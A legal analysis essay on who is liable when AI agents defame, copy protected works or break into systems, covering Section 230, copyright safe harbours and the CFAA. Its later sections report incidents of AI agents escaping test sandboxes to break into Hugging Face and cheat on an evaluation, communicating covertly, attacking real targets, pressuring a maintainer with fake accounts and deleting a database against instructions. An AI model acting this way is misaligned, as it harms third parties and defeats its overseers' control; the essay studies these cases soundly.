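A stranger's post is different because someone else plainly wrote it. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court protected a woman who had reposted another person's article in online discussion groups. Ana would have the same defence if her agent copied a false post from a public forum into its emails. The defence is less certain if the agent took the accusation from a private message in her inbox. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protects people who pass on a message only if they could reasonably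 think its author meant it for publication online.

Bambauer and Surdeanu worry that nobody can tell whether a chatbot has copied a statement or made it up, because it does not track where its words come from. But an agent's harness collects every page the agent opens, so a developer that keeps those pages can check whether the accusation was on one of them. Since the defendant has to prove the defence, a developer without such records may fail to establish it even when the words came from someone else.

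### Bouck and Suddeth

On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in Northern California ruled on two lawsuits over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. He denied Meta Section 230 protection in one and granted it in the other.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* were investors who had seen ads in which well-known financial figures, such as Savita Subramanian of Bank of America, appeared to promote investment groups. People who clicked ended up in WhatsApp chats, where scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a small Chinese company. The share price fell from $7.90 to 15 cents, and the investors claimed losses of more than $300 million.

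They said the scammers had used three of Meta's advertising tools. One chooses an ad's layout and placement, another mixes pictures and text that the advertiser supplies, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, writes new text and generates images. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints the judge's account of a test in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about earning 10% a week. The tool returned that line and others the journalist had not suggested, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things without a scammer's prompt, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

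The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, were financial advisers and brokers whose names and faces scammers had used in ads. They alleged that the scammers alone made the ads, but that Meta amplified them by using machine learning to find the people most likely to respond. Judge Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions that protected a discussion site and the dating app Grindr because their features for connecting people were neutral about what those people said.

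The schemes were nearly identical, so the different results came from what each group of plaintiffs said Meta had done. Seeborg had to take their allegations as true at that stage, and never found that Meta's tools wrote any particular ad. For Ana's agent, *Suddeth* suggests that a developer doesn't become the author of a stranger's words by choosing who receives them, while *Bouck* suggests that new sentences belong to the developer even when a user prompted them. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, similarly suggests that Section 230 no longer covers anything a model adds to the material it was given.

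Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, think *Bouck* is wrong. They argue that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. The tool's purpose is neutral in that sense, but its sentences are not, because it writes the dishonest advertiser's false claim. A search engine also treats everyone alike, but it does so without writing the claim.

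The ruling has a different weakness under *Roommates.com*, which required Meta to have contributed to whatever made the ads unlawful. When Seeborg returned to the case in June, he identified the endorsement as the crucial falsehood, because the investors would not have joined the groups without it. The scammers presumably came up with the idea of using Subramanian, and the sentences in the Reuters test were about returns. A stricter judge might have asked for evidence that Meta's software wrote some part of the false endorsement. This difficulty does not arise when Ana's agent invents an accusation, because the invented sentence is itself the libel.

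Meta also argued that it could not have known about the fraud, because software did most of its ad review. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance because of that choice. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, objects that this puts a company with automated review in a worse position than one with no review. The objection is fair, but the investors also made an argument that does not depend on review. They said that Meta learned of the fraud when a scammer asked its tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat group and enormous returns.

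### Why Bouck failed in June

The investors had defeated Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped write the ads, but the same argument later led to the dismissal of their case. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a federal statute of 1998, bars large class actions that use state law to complain of false statements connected with the purchase of certain traded shares. Meta argued that if it had helped write the ads, the lawsuit was about its own false statements, which had led the investors to buy shares. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed and dismissed the case on June 11.

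None of this would help the developer of Ana's agent, because the seller is a single business with a libel claim and nobody bought shares. Another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July. Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reports that investors have appealed. The appeals court could decide those cases entirely on securities law, and no appeals court has yet reviewed what Seeborg wrote about generated text.

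The advisers in *Suddeth* filed a narrower complaint. According to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026), they dropped their claims about the ads and now say the impersonation happened in WhatsApp chats. Meta calls that concession "fatal" because users wrote those messages. Seeborg heard arguments in early August.

### Should Section 230 cover generative tools?

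Bambauer and Surdeanu base their case for Section 230 protection partly on the statute's purpose, which was to let interactive services develop without the threat of ruinous lawsuits. They also argue that liability would not prevent many errors, since any chatbot that makes mistakes will eventually say something false about someone. They thought the harm was small because few people took ChatGPT's answers seriously.

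The last point was already debatable in 2023 and does not apply to agents. The seller's customers received an email from a fellow customer and had no reason to suspect that software had invented its contents. The argument about deterrence is also weaker for agents, because even a developer that cannot prevent its model from making things up can require the user's approval before it emails strangers.

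Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, reads the text differently from Bambauer and Surdeanu. He told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that the law protects a company only if it did not contribute to creating or developing the content, and that when ChatGPT creates something unlawful, "Section 230 will not be a defense". A legislator's later opinion does not bind a court, but Cox's reading follows the statute's definition closely. Under his reading, Section 230 would not protect the developer for the accusation the agent invented, but it would still protect the developer when the agent only forwards what Ana or a stranger wrote.

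A 2023 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have gone further and removed generative AI from Section 230 altogether. Jess Miers, a law professor, thinks AI companies at least partly create what their chatbots write, but she opposes a blanket rule. At a panel that Hiroki reports, she argued that it could also affect ranking, sorting and editing, which websites have done to other people's content for decades. In the case of Ana's forwarded email, a broad enough exclusion would make a developer answer for a sentence that Ana wrote herself, just because an AI model sent it. Miers would prefer a new immunity designed for text that a user and a model produce together, and she finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around a company's reasonable safeguards.

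### Google's own words in Munich

Germany has no Section 230, but its courts long gave search engines similar protection. A search engine was liable for a page it linked to only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich refused to extend that rule to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results.

Two publishing companies had complained that Google's AI summaries linked them to subscription scams. One summary began "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source it cited was an article that did not mention the publishers. The judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google's system had arranged the material in its own words and made claims that none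 of the sources contained. They added that the publishers could not sue the cited websites' owners for something those websites had never said, so the publishers would have had little recourse if Google had kept its host privilege.

Google argued that users know they should check what an AI tells them. The court replied that readers may take a complete answer at face value, and that a summary everyone had to verify would be of little use. It also noted that Google could have compared the summary with its sources but did not, even after the publishers complained. The court banned most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition. The order is preliminary, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal.

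Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this position from different areas of law. In 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and in May 2026 an appeals court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law. Convergence may be too strong a word for now, because a Frankfurt court accepted the principle but rejected the claim after finding that the disputed summary was not false, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule on the Hamm case.

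The Munich reasoning applies only partly to Ana's agent. As in the Munich case, the developer controls the system and the accusation appeared in no source. But Google published the summaries on its own page, while the emails went out in Ana's name and recipients would have assumed they were hers. The seller could also try to sue Ana. A German court might therefore start with her and ask what she should have done to supervise the agent.

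### Conduits and hosts in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has separate rules for companies that carry messages and companies that store them. A conduit, such as an email carrier, is not liable for what it transmits as long as it does not start the transmission, choose the recipients, or select or change the content. A host, which stores material at a user's request, is not liable while it does not know the material is illegal, but once it finds out it must act quickly to remove the material or block access to it. The Act bars governments from giving either one a general duty to monitor.

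If Ana writes an email and names the recipients, the agent provider can plausibly call itself a conduit, but not if the agent picks the recipients or rewrites her text. Under European law, choosing the audience is thus enough to lose the conduit's protection, though *Suddeth* treats that choice as harmless. The hosting rule covers information that a user provides, so it would not cover an accusation that the provider's own software made up. PPC Land describes the Munich ruling as denying Google the hosting exemption for the same reason.

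American and European law differ most on the stranger's post. An American host can ignore the seller's complaint and keep its protection, whereas a European host that learns the post is illegal has to act. The Digital Services Act protects only service providers, so it doesn't protect Ana. If her agent spread the post in Germany, she would need a defence under German defamation law.

### The tool, the user or the developer

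*Constructing AI Speech* (Kaminski and Jones, 2024) argues that lawyers should not rely on the technology to determine who is speaking. Each area of law describes AI in terms of its own goals. AI is a puzzle for free-speech law, which looks for a speaker with intentions, but not for consumer-protection law, which regulates businesses. According to a summary of the essay in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, the law can attribute AI output to the tool, the user or the developer, and each choice serves different values. Kaminski and Jones want lawmakers to decide first which values they care about.

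Ana's agent invented the accusation against the seller. If a court attributes it to the tool alone, companies can release agents freely, but the seller bears the loss. Attributing it to Ana encourages people to watch what they delegate, but makes her answer for a sentence she had no reason to expect. If the court attributes it to the developer, the seller can seek compensation from the company best able to change the agent's behaviour. That company may then make its agents refuse to send any harsh complaint, even a true one, because it cannot tell whether a user's machine really was used.

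Legislators can weigh these effects openly, but judges applying Section 230 have less discretion because Congress has already told them to look for whoever created or developed the words. Still, "development" is vague enough that judges have to choose how to interpret it, especially when a user supplies a suspicion and the agent states it as fact.

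## Copies: who makes them, and when the copyright safe harbour applies

Ana's agent copied a copyrighted repair manual while it was comparing coffee machines. Section 230 does not apply to copyright claims, but copyright law has its own safe harbour for online services and its own test for who acted.

In general, only the publisher may copy the manual or let others copy it. Anyone else who copies it without permission infringes directly, even if they didn't know it was protected, unless an exception such as fair use applies. If no exception applies, the dispute is mostly about who made the copy, which is unclear online. Eric Goldman asks his law students whether browsing the web is infringement and, if so, who infringes. In his comments on McCarthy's post, he writes that the question astonishes them because they assume courts settled it long ago.

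### Who pressed the button

In 1995 a federal judge in California refused to hold the internet provider Netcom directly liable for copyright infringement after its computers automatically copied a protected work that a customer had posted. The judge reasoned that Netcom had only run a system that someone else used, and that direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation", which lawyers call the volitional conduct requirement. The requirement concerns who caused a particular copy, and a person can meet it without meaning to break the law.

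The best-known application is the Second Circuit's *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), usually called the Cablevision case. Cablevision, a cable television company, planned a video recorder that stored recordings on the company's servers. A customer would choose a programme with a remote control, and Cablevision's system would save it on hard disk space reserved for that customer. Studios and television networks sued Cablevision for direct infringement only. The trial judge ruled that Cablevision made the copies, though at its customers' request.

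The appeals court reversed. Cablevision designed and maintained the system, but a customer ordered the copy of a specific programme. With an ordinary video recorder, the copier is "the person who actually presses the button", whoever built or owns the machine. The judges saw too little difference between that person and Cablevision's customer to hold the company responsible for making the copy.

Two comparisons in the opinion matter for AI agents. The trial judge had likened Cablevision to a copy shop that makes course packs for professors, which is directly liable for its copies. The Second Circuit answered that a copy shop's customer asks a human employee, who then decides to run the machine, whereas Cablevision's customers gave commands to a system that "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct". The court also contrasted the recorder with video on demand, where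 Cablevision itself picks the programmes on offer. It left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else had made the copy.

Cablevision's system also held a short piece of every programme in memory before any customer asked for anything. No piece of data stayed for more than 1.2 seconds, which the court thought too short to count as a copy. An AI agent may keep material for much longer, because the harness adds each page to the text that the model reads. An agent could therefore make copies in the legal sense before it saves a file.

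### If Ana names the file

Suppose Ana had sent her agent a link to the manual and told it to save the file. Under the Cablevision reasoning, she would have made the copy, because she ordered a copy of a specific work and the software carried out her order. This would be true even if the file were saved on the agent provider's servers, since Cablevision's customers made their copies on Cablevision's disks. The machine's location, which helped Perplexity so much in its dispute with Amazon, matters much less here.

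This result is less comfortable if Ana names the manual but leaves the agent to find it, and the agent takes a pirated copy when the manufacturer offers a free one. She chose the work, but the agent made the choice that caused the infringement. A court that followed the Cablevision case closely would probably still hold Ana liable, because she asked for that manual and not knowing the source is no defence.

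### If the agent finds the file unasked

In the original story, Ana asked for a coffee machine and never mentioned a manual, so nobody ordered a copy of a specific work. The agent resembles the copy shop's employee because it decided to make the copy, but it is not a person. The agent's provider resembles a video-on-demand company because the provider's product selected the work, although nobody there picked this manual.

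In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sets up further agents that copy protected material in bulk. They argue that the user's request is too general to count as a volitional act of copying. They think claims of indirect liability against the user and the developer may also fail, which would leave the copyright owner with nobody to hold responsible.

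A court could reach that result, but it could also reasonably avoid it. The judges in the Cablevision case were choosing between a company and a customer who had each acted deliberately, and they had no reason to consider a copy that nobody ordered. Causation is also part of the *Netcom* test. In *CoStar v. LoopNet*, a 2004 decision that the Second Circuit quoted with approval, another appeals court looked for conduct with a "sufficiently close and causal" link to the copying. A company that builds an agent to find and save documents on its own initiative has a closer link to this copy than Ana does. The company will reply that Cablevision also built a copying system and was not the copier. But Cablevision's system saved a programme only when a customer asked for it, and without such a request the main reason for blaming the customer no longer applies.

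The publisher could also sue Ana, on the theory that the agent is her tool and its copies are hers. Being asleep would not excuse her, because direct infringement does not require knowledge. But the theory is weaker here than in contract law, because she never asked the agent to copy anything, whereas she asked for a purchase and only the price was wrong.

Agents do choose copyrighted works without being told to. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave agents commercial tasks, such as choosing the main picture for a website or a design for a T-shirt. The agents chose from 200 photographs, half in the public domain and half copyrighted, matched for subject and quality. An agent could tell which were copyrighted only by reading a notice in each file's metadata. Every task could be done with public-domain pictures alone, but agents based on the 11 models tested picked copyrighted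 ones.

With a neutral request, the agents broke the rules about as often as human participants without legal training. When the request included a reminder to respect intellectual property, the agents broke them less often, but still substantially more often than people who got the same reminder. Some open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, also chose more copyrighted pictures when the user was in a hurry or dismissed licensing concerns. The newest model tested dates from December 2025, so today's agents may behave differently. But the results make it harder for a provider to call unrequested copying a rare and unforeseeable event, and they suggest that a sentence about copyright in Ana's prompt would not have reliably protected her.

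### Liability for someone else's copy

Even if Ana made the copy, the publisher would rather sue the company. Copyright law has two kinds of secondary liability, or liability for another person's infringement. Vicarious liability applies to someone who has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it. Contributory liability applies to someone who helps. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that for about fifty years appeals courts imposed contributory liability on anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

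The Supreme Court replaced that test on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Cox sells internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices of suspected piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion.

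All nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for instance by advertising its software as a tool for piracy, or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson would also have allowed liability for companies that intentionally aid an infringer, but they thought Cox did not know enough about who was infringing.

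An agent that shops, writes and books flights has substantial lawful uses. If Ana names the manual, the agent's provider is therefore safe from a contributory claim unless it promoted the product for piracy. Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product, because a service provider has an ongoing relationship with its users and can learn which of them infringe. The criticism applies more strongly to an agent provider, because its model takes part in each download. But the majority's rule requires intent, and a provider can be closely involved in a copy without intending it.

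*Cox* also weakens a premise of the Cablevision case. The Second Circuit defined direct infringement narrowly in part because contributory liability "stands ready to provide adequate protection to copyrighted works". Contributory liability now provides much less protection, so publishers have more reason to argue that the agent provider made the copy itself. A judge who finds the alternatives to direct liability inadequate may be more receptive to that argument than the Second Circuit was in 2008.

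The Supreme Court did not rule on vicarious liability, and Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on it more. An agent provider can supervise its agent far more closely than Cox could supervise a household's internet use, for example by making the harness block certain downloads. The financial element is harder to prove. The appeals court in *Cox* had rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether they infringed or not. A claim based on Ana's subscription would probably fail for the same reason, unless the publisher could show that people buy the product for its ability to obtain protected files. Both kinds of secondary liability also require a direct infringer, so the provider would not be secondarily liable if a court decided that nobody made the unrequested copy.

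### The four safe harbours

In 1998 Congress gave online services a further defence in Section 512 of the Copyright Act (*Title 17* of the U.S. Code). The section contains four safe harbours, each for a different function. A company that qualifies for one owes no damages for the infringement it covers and faces only limited court orders.

| Safe harbour | What it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
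| Conduit | Carrying material across a network, with brief storage on the way | Someone else starts the transmission, and the company does not select or change the material |
| Caching | Temporary copies that make later requests faster | Someone else put the material online, and the company passes it on unchanged |
| Hosting | Storage "at the direction of a user" | The company does not know of the infringement or acts quickly once it does, removes material after a valid notice, and does not profit directly from infringement it can control |
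| Linking | Links, indexes and search tools | The same three conditions as for hosting |

All four also require a company to have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, but none requires it to monitor its users. A company that misses a condition can still argue that it did not infringe.

The condition about profit and control is the most awkward one for an agent. A host or linking service loses its protection if it has the "right and ability to control" the infringing activity and receives a financial benefit directly attributable to it. Courts have held that control means more than the power to delete a file, because every host needs that power to comply with removal notices. They look for "substantial influence" over what users do, so a company has a reason to supervise less.

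The Second Circuit returned to this condition in February 2026 in *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.*, where a photographer sued a stock-image company over pictures that other people had uploaded. Shutterstock's employees looked at every upload, usually for 10 to 20 seconds, and approved about 93%. They rejected some for poor focus or lighting but could make an exception for an unusual shot. The court held that a host loses the safe harbour if it applies its own aesthetic, editorial or marketing judgment case by case, because the storage is then no longer at the user's direction. A host may still routinely screen for unlawful material. The court sent the case back for a factfinder to decide which kind of review Shutterstock did and whether it had substantial influence over its contributors.

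### Fetching, storing and reposting

The provider of Ana's agent would struggle to qualify for the conduit safe harbour when the agent fetches the manual. That safe harbour covers material "of the user's choosing" sent between points the user specifies. Ana chose the file only in the version of the example where she named it, and even then the agent keeps a copy after the transmission ends. The caching safe harbour does not fit either, because the agent saves the manual to finish a task, not to speed up other people's requests.

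The hosting safe harbour is more promising for the provider if Ana names the file and the agent saves it in storage that the provider runs. She directed the storage, much as if she had uploaded the manual herself, so the provider is protected if it meets the other conditions. The publisher would object that the provider's software also fetched the file, and no court has said whether fetching counts as part of the storage. If the file is on Ana's laptop, the hosting rule does not apply.

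When the agent finds the manual without being asked, no user has directed the storage. The provider should not gain the safe harbour by arguing that software selected this file, whereas *McGucken* concerned "manual" review by employees. The court took its rule from a congressional report that excludes material present through a company's "own acts or decisions", and an automatic system can carry out a company's decision just as an employee can. Congress wrote Section 512 on the assumption that companies carry or store what users submit. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* observes that generative AI disrupts that assumption.

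The hosting rule thus helps the provider most when Ana names the file, although under the Cablevision case and *Cox* the provider already faces little risk of liability in that situation. When the agent chooses the file, the provider may be liable as a direct infringer and probably has no safe harbour. Sotomayor warned that the majority in *Cox* had made the safe harbour obsolete for companies that sell internet access. Ochoa thinks hosts still need it, because they can be directly or vicariously liable without intending to infringe. Agent providers also need the safe harbour for this reason, but will find it harder to qualify for.

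If the agent then posts the manual on a public forum, the forum can use the hosting rule because the file came from a user's account. The rule does not protect whoever posted it. Ana cannot use Section 512 because she is not a service provider, and her agent's provider cannot use the hosting rule for this copy because it does not host the forum. The publisher would have to establish separately who made the copy on the forum.

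The provider is much easier to protect if its agent only sends Ana a link to the manual. The linking rule covers references and pointers, whether or not a user chose the destination. The provider would still have to remove the link after a valid notice and meet the condition on profit and control. If Ana then opened the link and saved the manual, she would have started the copying herself.

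## Acts nobody asked for: break-ins, damage and the requirement of intent

Ana can infringe copyright without knowing it, but she cannot commit a hacking offence that way. Her agent's last act overnight was to break into the shop's internal price database. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity, a court might well find that Ana, as the user, entered it. But the federal hacking statute, the CFAA, applies only to people who enter intentionally, and Ana was asleep and had never heard of the database.

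Treating the agent as Ana's tool can make its acts legally hers, but it doesn't show that she intended them. If she starts a robot mower and it flattens her neighbour's tulips, a court may treat the mower's movements as hers even though she never meant to flatten the tulips.

### What the defendant must have intended

Four offences in the U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 1030*, which contains the CFAA, could fit a break-in by an AI agent. Each combines a mental state about the entry with another about the damage.

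| Offence | Entry | Damage | Longest sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking information, (a)(2) | Intentional | None needed | One year, or five in some cases, such as a break-in for financial gain |
| Sending harmful code or commands, (a)(5)(A) | None needed, but the defendant must knowingly cause the transmission | Intentional | Ten years, but 20 for knowingly or recklessly causing serious injury and up to life for causing death that way |
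| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless | Five years |
| Other damage, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | Any damage that also causes a loss | One year |

The ten-year and five-year limits for damage apply only if the harm is serious enough, for example if it costs the victims $5,000 in a year. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. An agent that only reads the shop's prices has probably damaged nothing, so Ana's case belongs in the first row. If the agent had also deleted records or locked out the staff, a prosecutor could consider the other three offences.

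Recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, appears only once in the table, where it applies to the damage and not the entry. Three of the offences require intentional entry, and the fourth requires intentional damage. A prosecutor must therefore always show that a person meant to enter or harm a computer without permission.

In Ana's case, it is hard to find a person who intended the break-in. Ana wanted a coffee machine. The agent provider's staff wanted to sell a product that completes errands, and they had probably never heard of this shop's database. A deployer is in much the same position. Suppose the shop tells its own purchasing agent to get good terms from suppliers, and the agent breaks into a supplier's files to see how low it can bid. The shop's managers only wanted cheaper stock. A company's intentions normally come from the people who work for it, and an AI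 model is not an employee.

The agent may have left a written record that looks like intent. In the Singapore working group's hypothetical, Alice's assistant acknowledged her instruction to ask first and then disregarded it. A prosecutor could use such a passage from a human suspect's diary as evidence of intent, but an agent's log does not record any person's state of mind. It helps show what happened, and perhaps what a monitoring system could have caught.

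*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, sorts the possible cases by what the user asked for. The easy case is a user who orders a break-in. Federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it personally, so it doesn't matter that software did the work. The hardest case is an agent that does something neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, because a prosecutor may not be able to prove that anyone had the required intent.

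Between these is the user who gives a vague goal to an agent known to be good at hacking. The firm thinks a court might then ask whether the break-in was a foreseeable result of the instruction. That question fits a negligence case, but foreseeing that something may happen is not the same as intending it. The firm's other suggestion, wilful blindness, is more promising. Courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. This could apply to a sales manager whose agent keeps obtaining competitors' confidential price lists, and who tells the staff not to look at the logs. Judges commonly treat people as intending what they know is practically certain to happen, so a manager who uses the agent again is in real danger of being found to have intended the next break-in. Wilful blindness would not cover Ana, who has not avoided learning anything.

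### The 2026 break-ins

These problems were mostly hypothetical until July 21, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the models a test of hacking skill. It had reduced their safeguards to find out the most they could do, and had put them in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test.

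METR, which evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that, by an oversight, were impossible to complete honestly. The investigators also found that some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined it anyway.

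OpenAI set the task and had the best chance of stopping what followed. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes a timeline that would matter to a prosecutor. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On July 5, after an outage, the company opened a security incident. It fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed the tests, but the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until July 20.

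The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models to break into fictional targets and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environment. One model kept attacking after its reasoning identified the target as real. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest of the three models stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

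Anthropic set those tasks. It accepts that it or Irregular might have prevented the incidents by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests. The organisations could not have helped, since the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular could have prevented this by closing the connection, and Meta by checking that it was closed. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR, attributed the failure to human error, which fairly describes the open connection but does not identify anyone who wanted the attack.

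In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. It had set the task, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler stresses that it had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards. The institute could therefore have stopped the agent by keeping it offline or by reviewing what it sent. Its follow-up report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), found that in replays the model attacked just as often when the institute told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. This undercuts the explanation that the model merely thought the maintainer was fictional.

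The hacking statute fits this incident poorly even apart from intent, because anyone may submit code to a public project. Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of the platform's terms may be the most immediate claim. That is an odd result for fake accounts and malicious code, but an attempt to cause damage is a crime only if somebody intended the damage.

Other crimes have their own mental elements. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The people running such a test choose the task and decide whether messages can leave the test environment, so they could have stopped this one. But false-reporting offences generally apply only to someone who knows the report is false. An explainer from the law and policy site Just Security defines acting knowingly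 as being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Testers who learned of the tip only afterwards would not have been aware of those facts when the model sent it.

An agent can also cause damage in a system it is allowed to use. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin set the task, and his instruction was the only way most users know to prevent such damage. Replit could have prevented it more reliably by keeping the agent's experiments apart from live data, which its chief executive promised to do afterwards. Lemkin got his data back. The hacking statute was little help to him because he had given the agent access to the database and nobody at Replit had meant to destroy anything.

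### Could nobody be liable?

The British law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the entry into Hugging Face's servers that OpenAI described would probably fall under the CFAA if a human had done it. The difficulty, it says, is that no individual directed it. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned more generally in October 2026 that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, and that "no one could be liable" for it.

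Others share the concern. Just Security's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) attributes the problem to a hacking law that assumes a human intended the break-in. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the remaining gaps are largest for the companies that develop models. Weil's claim is strongest for criminal liability. It is weaker as a claim about all liability, because a victim can also sue a company for carelessness, and whether that suit would succeed depends on tort law. The victim could not bring it under the CFAA, which expressly rules out claims for negligent software design.

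Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, thinks people are exaggerating the problem. At a Reuters event on September 25, recounted in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), he said he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose". He compared agents to ordinary tools, which nobody treats as the problem when they carry out a person's order. He added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed the systems carrying out instructions.

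Anthropic's case largely supports this. Its models broke into companies after Anthropic told them to break into something, and Anthropic says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's case fits less well. OpenAI had told each agent to attack a particular piece of test software, alone, and it describes the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some of the agents' reasoning supports that description, including one agent's comment that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

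Ferguson's rule has a worse problem outside the laboratory, where users like Ana also give instructions. If whoever gave the instruction is liable for what the agent does, Ana is liable for the break-in and the company that built an agent capable of it is not. Reuters took Ferguson to mean developers who instruct agents, which is a more sensible rule, but the developer's instructions, like Ana's, didn't mention databases. To hold anyone liable, a court would have to decide whether the agent was carrying out its instructions or departing from them when it broke in, which the rule was supposed to settle.

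### What Executive Order 14409 does

Alston & Bird finds support for the tool view in an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the word "tool" only for cybersecurity products, not for agents. But section 4 implies that a person is using the agent. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise existing criminal laws against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", and it gives "employing AI agents" to take data for a criminal purpose as an example.

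The order fits a criminal who sends an agent to break into a bank, because someone who uses an agent that way has a purpose. It fits Ana's case badly and a failed test not much better. The order also creates no new offence and covers only access that is already illegal. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but cannot remove the word "intentionally" from a statute.

The offences are the same, although prosecutors have new priorities and the models have new abilities. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) therefore overstate the order's effect when they write in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that the order and the incidents together may expose companies to liability "that did not exist just a few months ago".

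### Does recklessness fill the gap?

Cohen and colleagues also make the most developed argument that the existing statute is enough, relying on the offence of reckless damage. A company that tells a highly capable model to exploit software, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside world has arguably ignored a known risk. In effect, the company has knowingly used a dangerous instrument and should answer for what the instrument does.

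In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and disabled many of them. He had not meant to cause that damage, and the program spread without his involvement after he released it. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a trial court let a car owner's claim proceed over unintended damage from a software update that Porsche sent to its cars.

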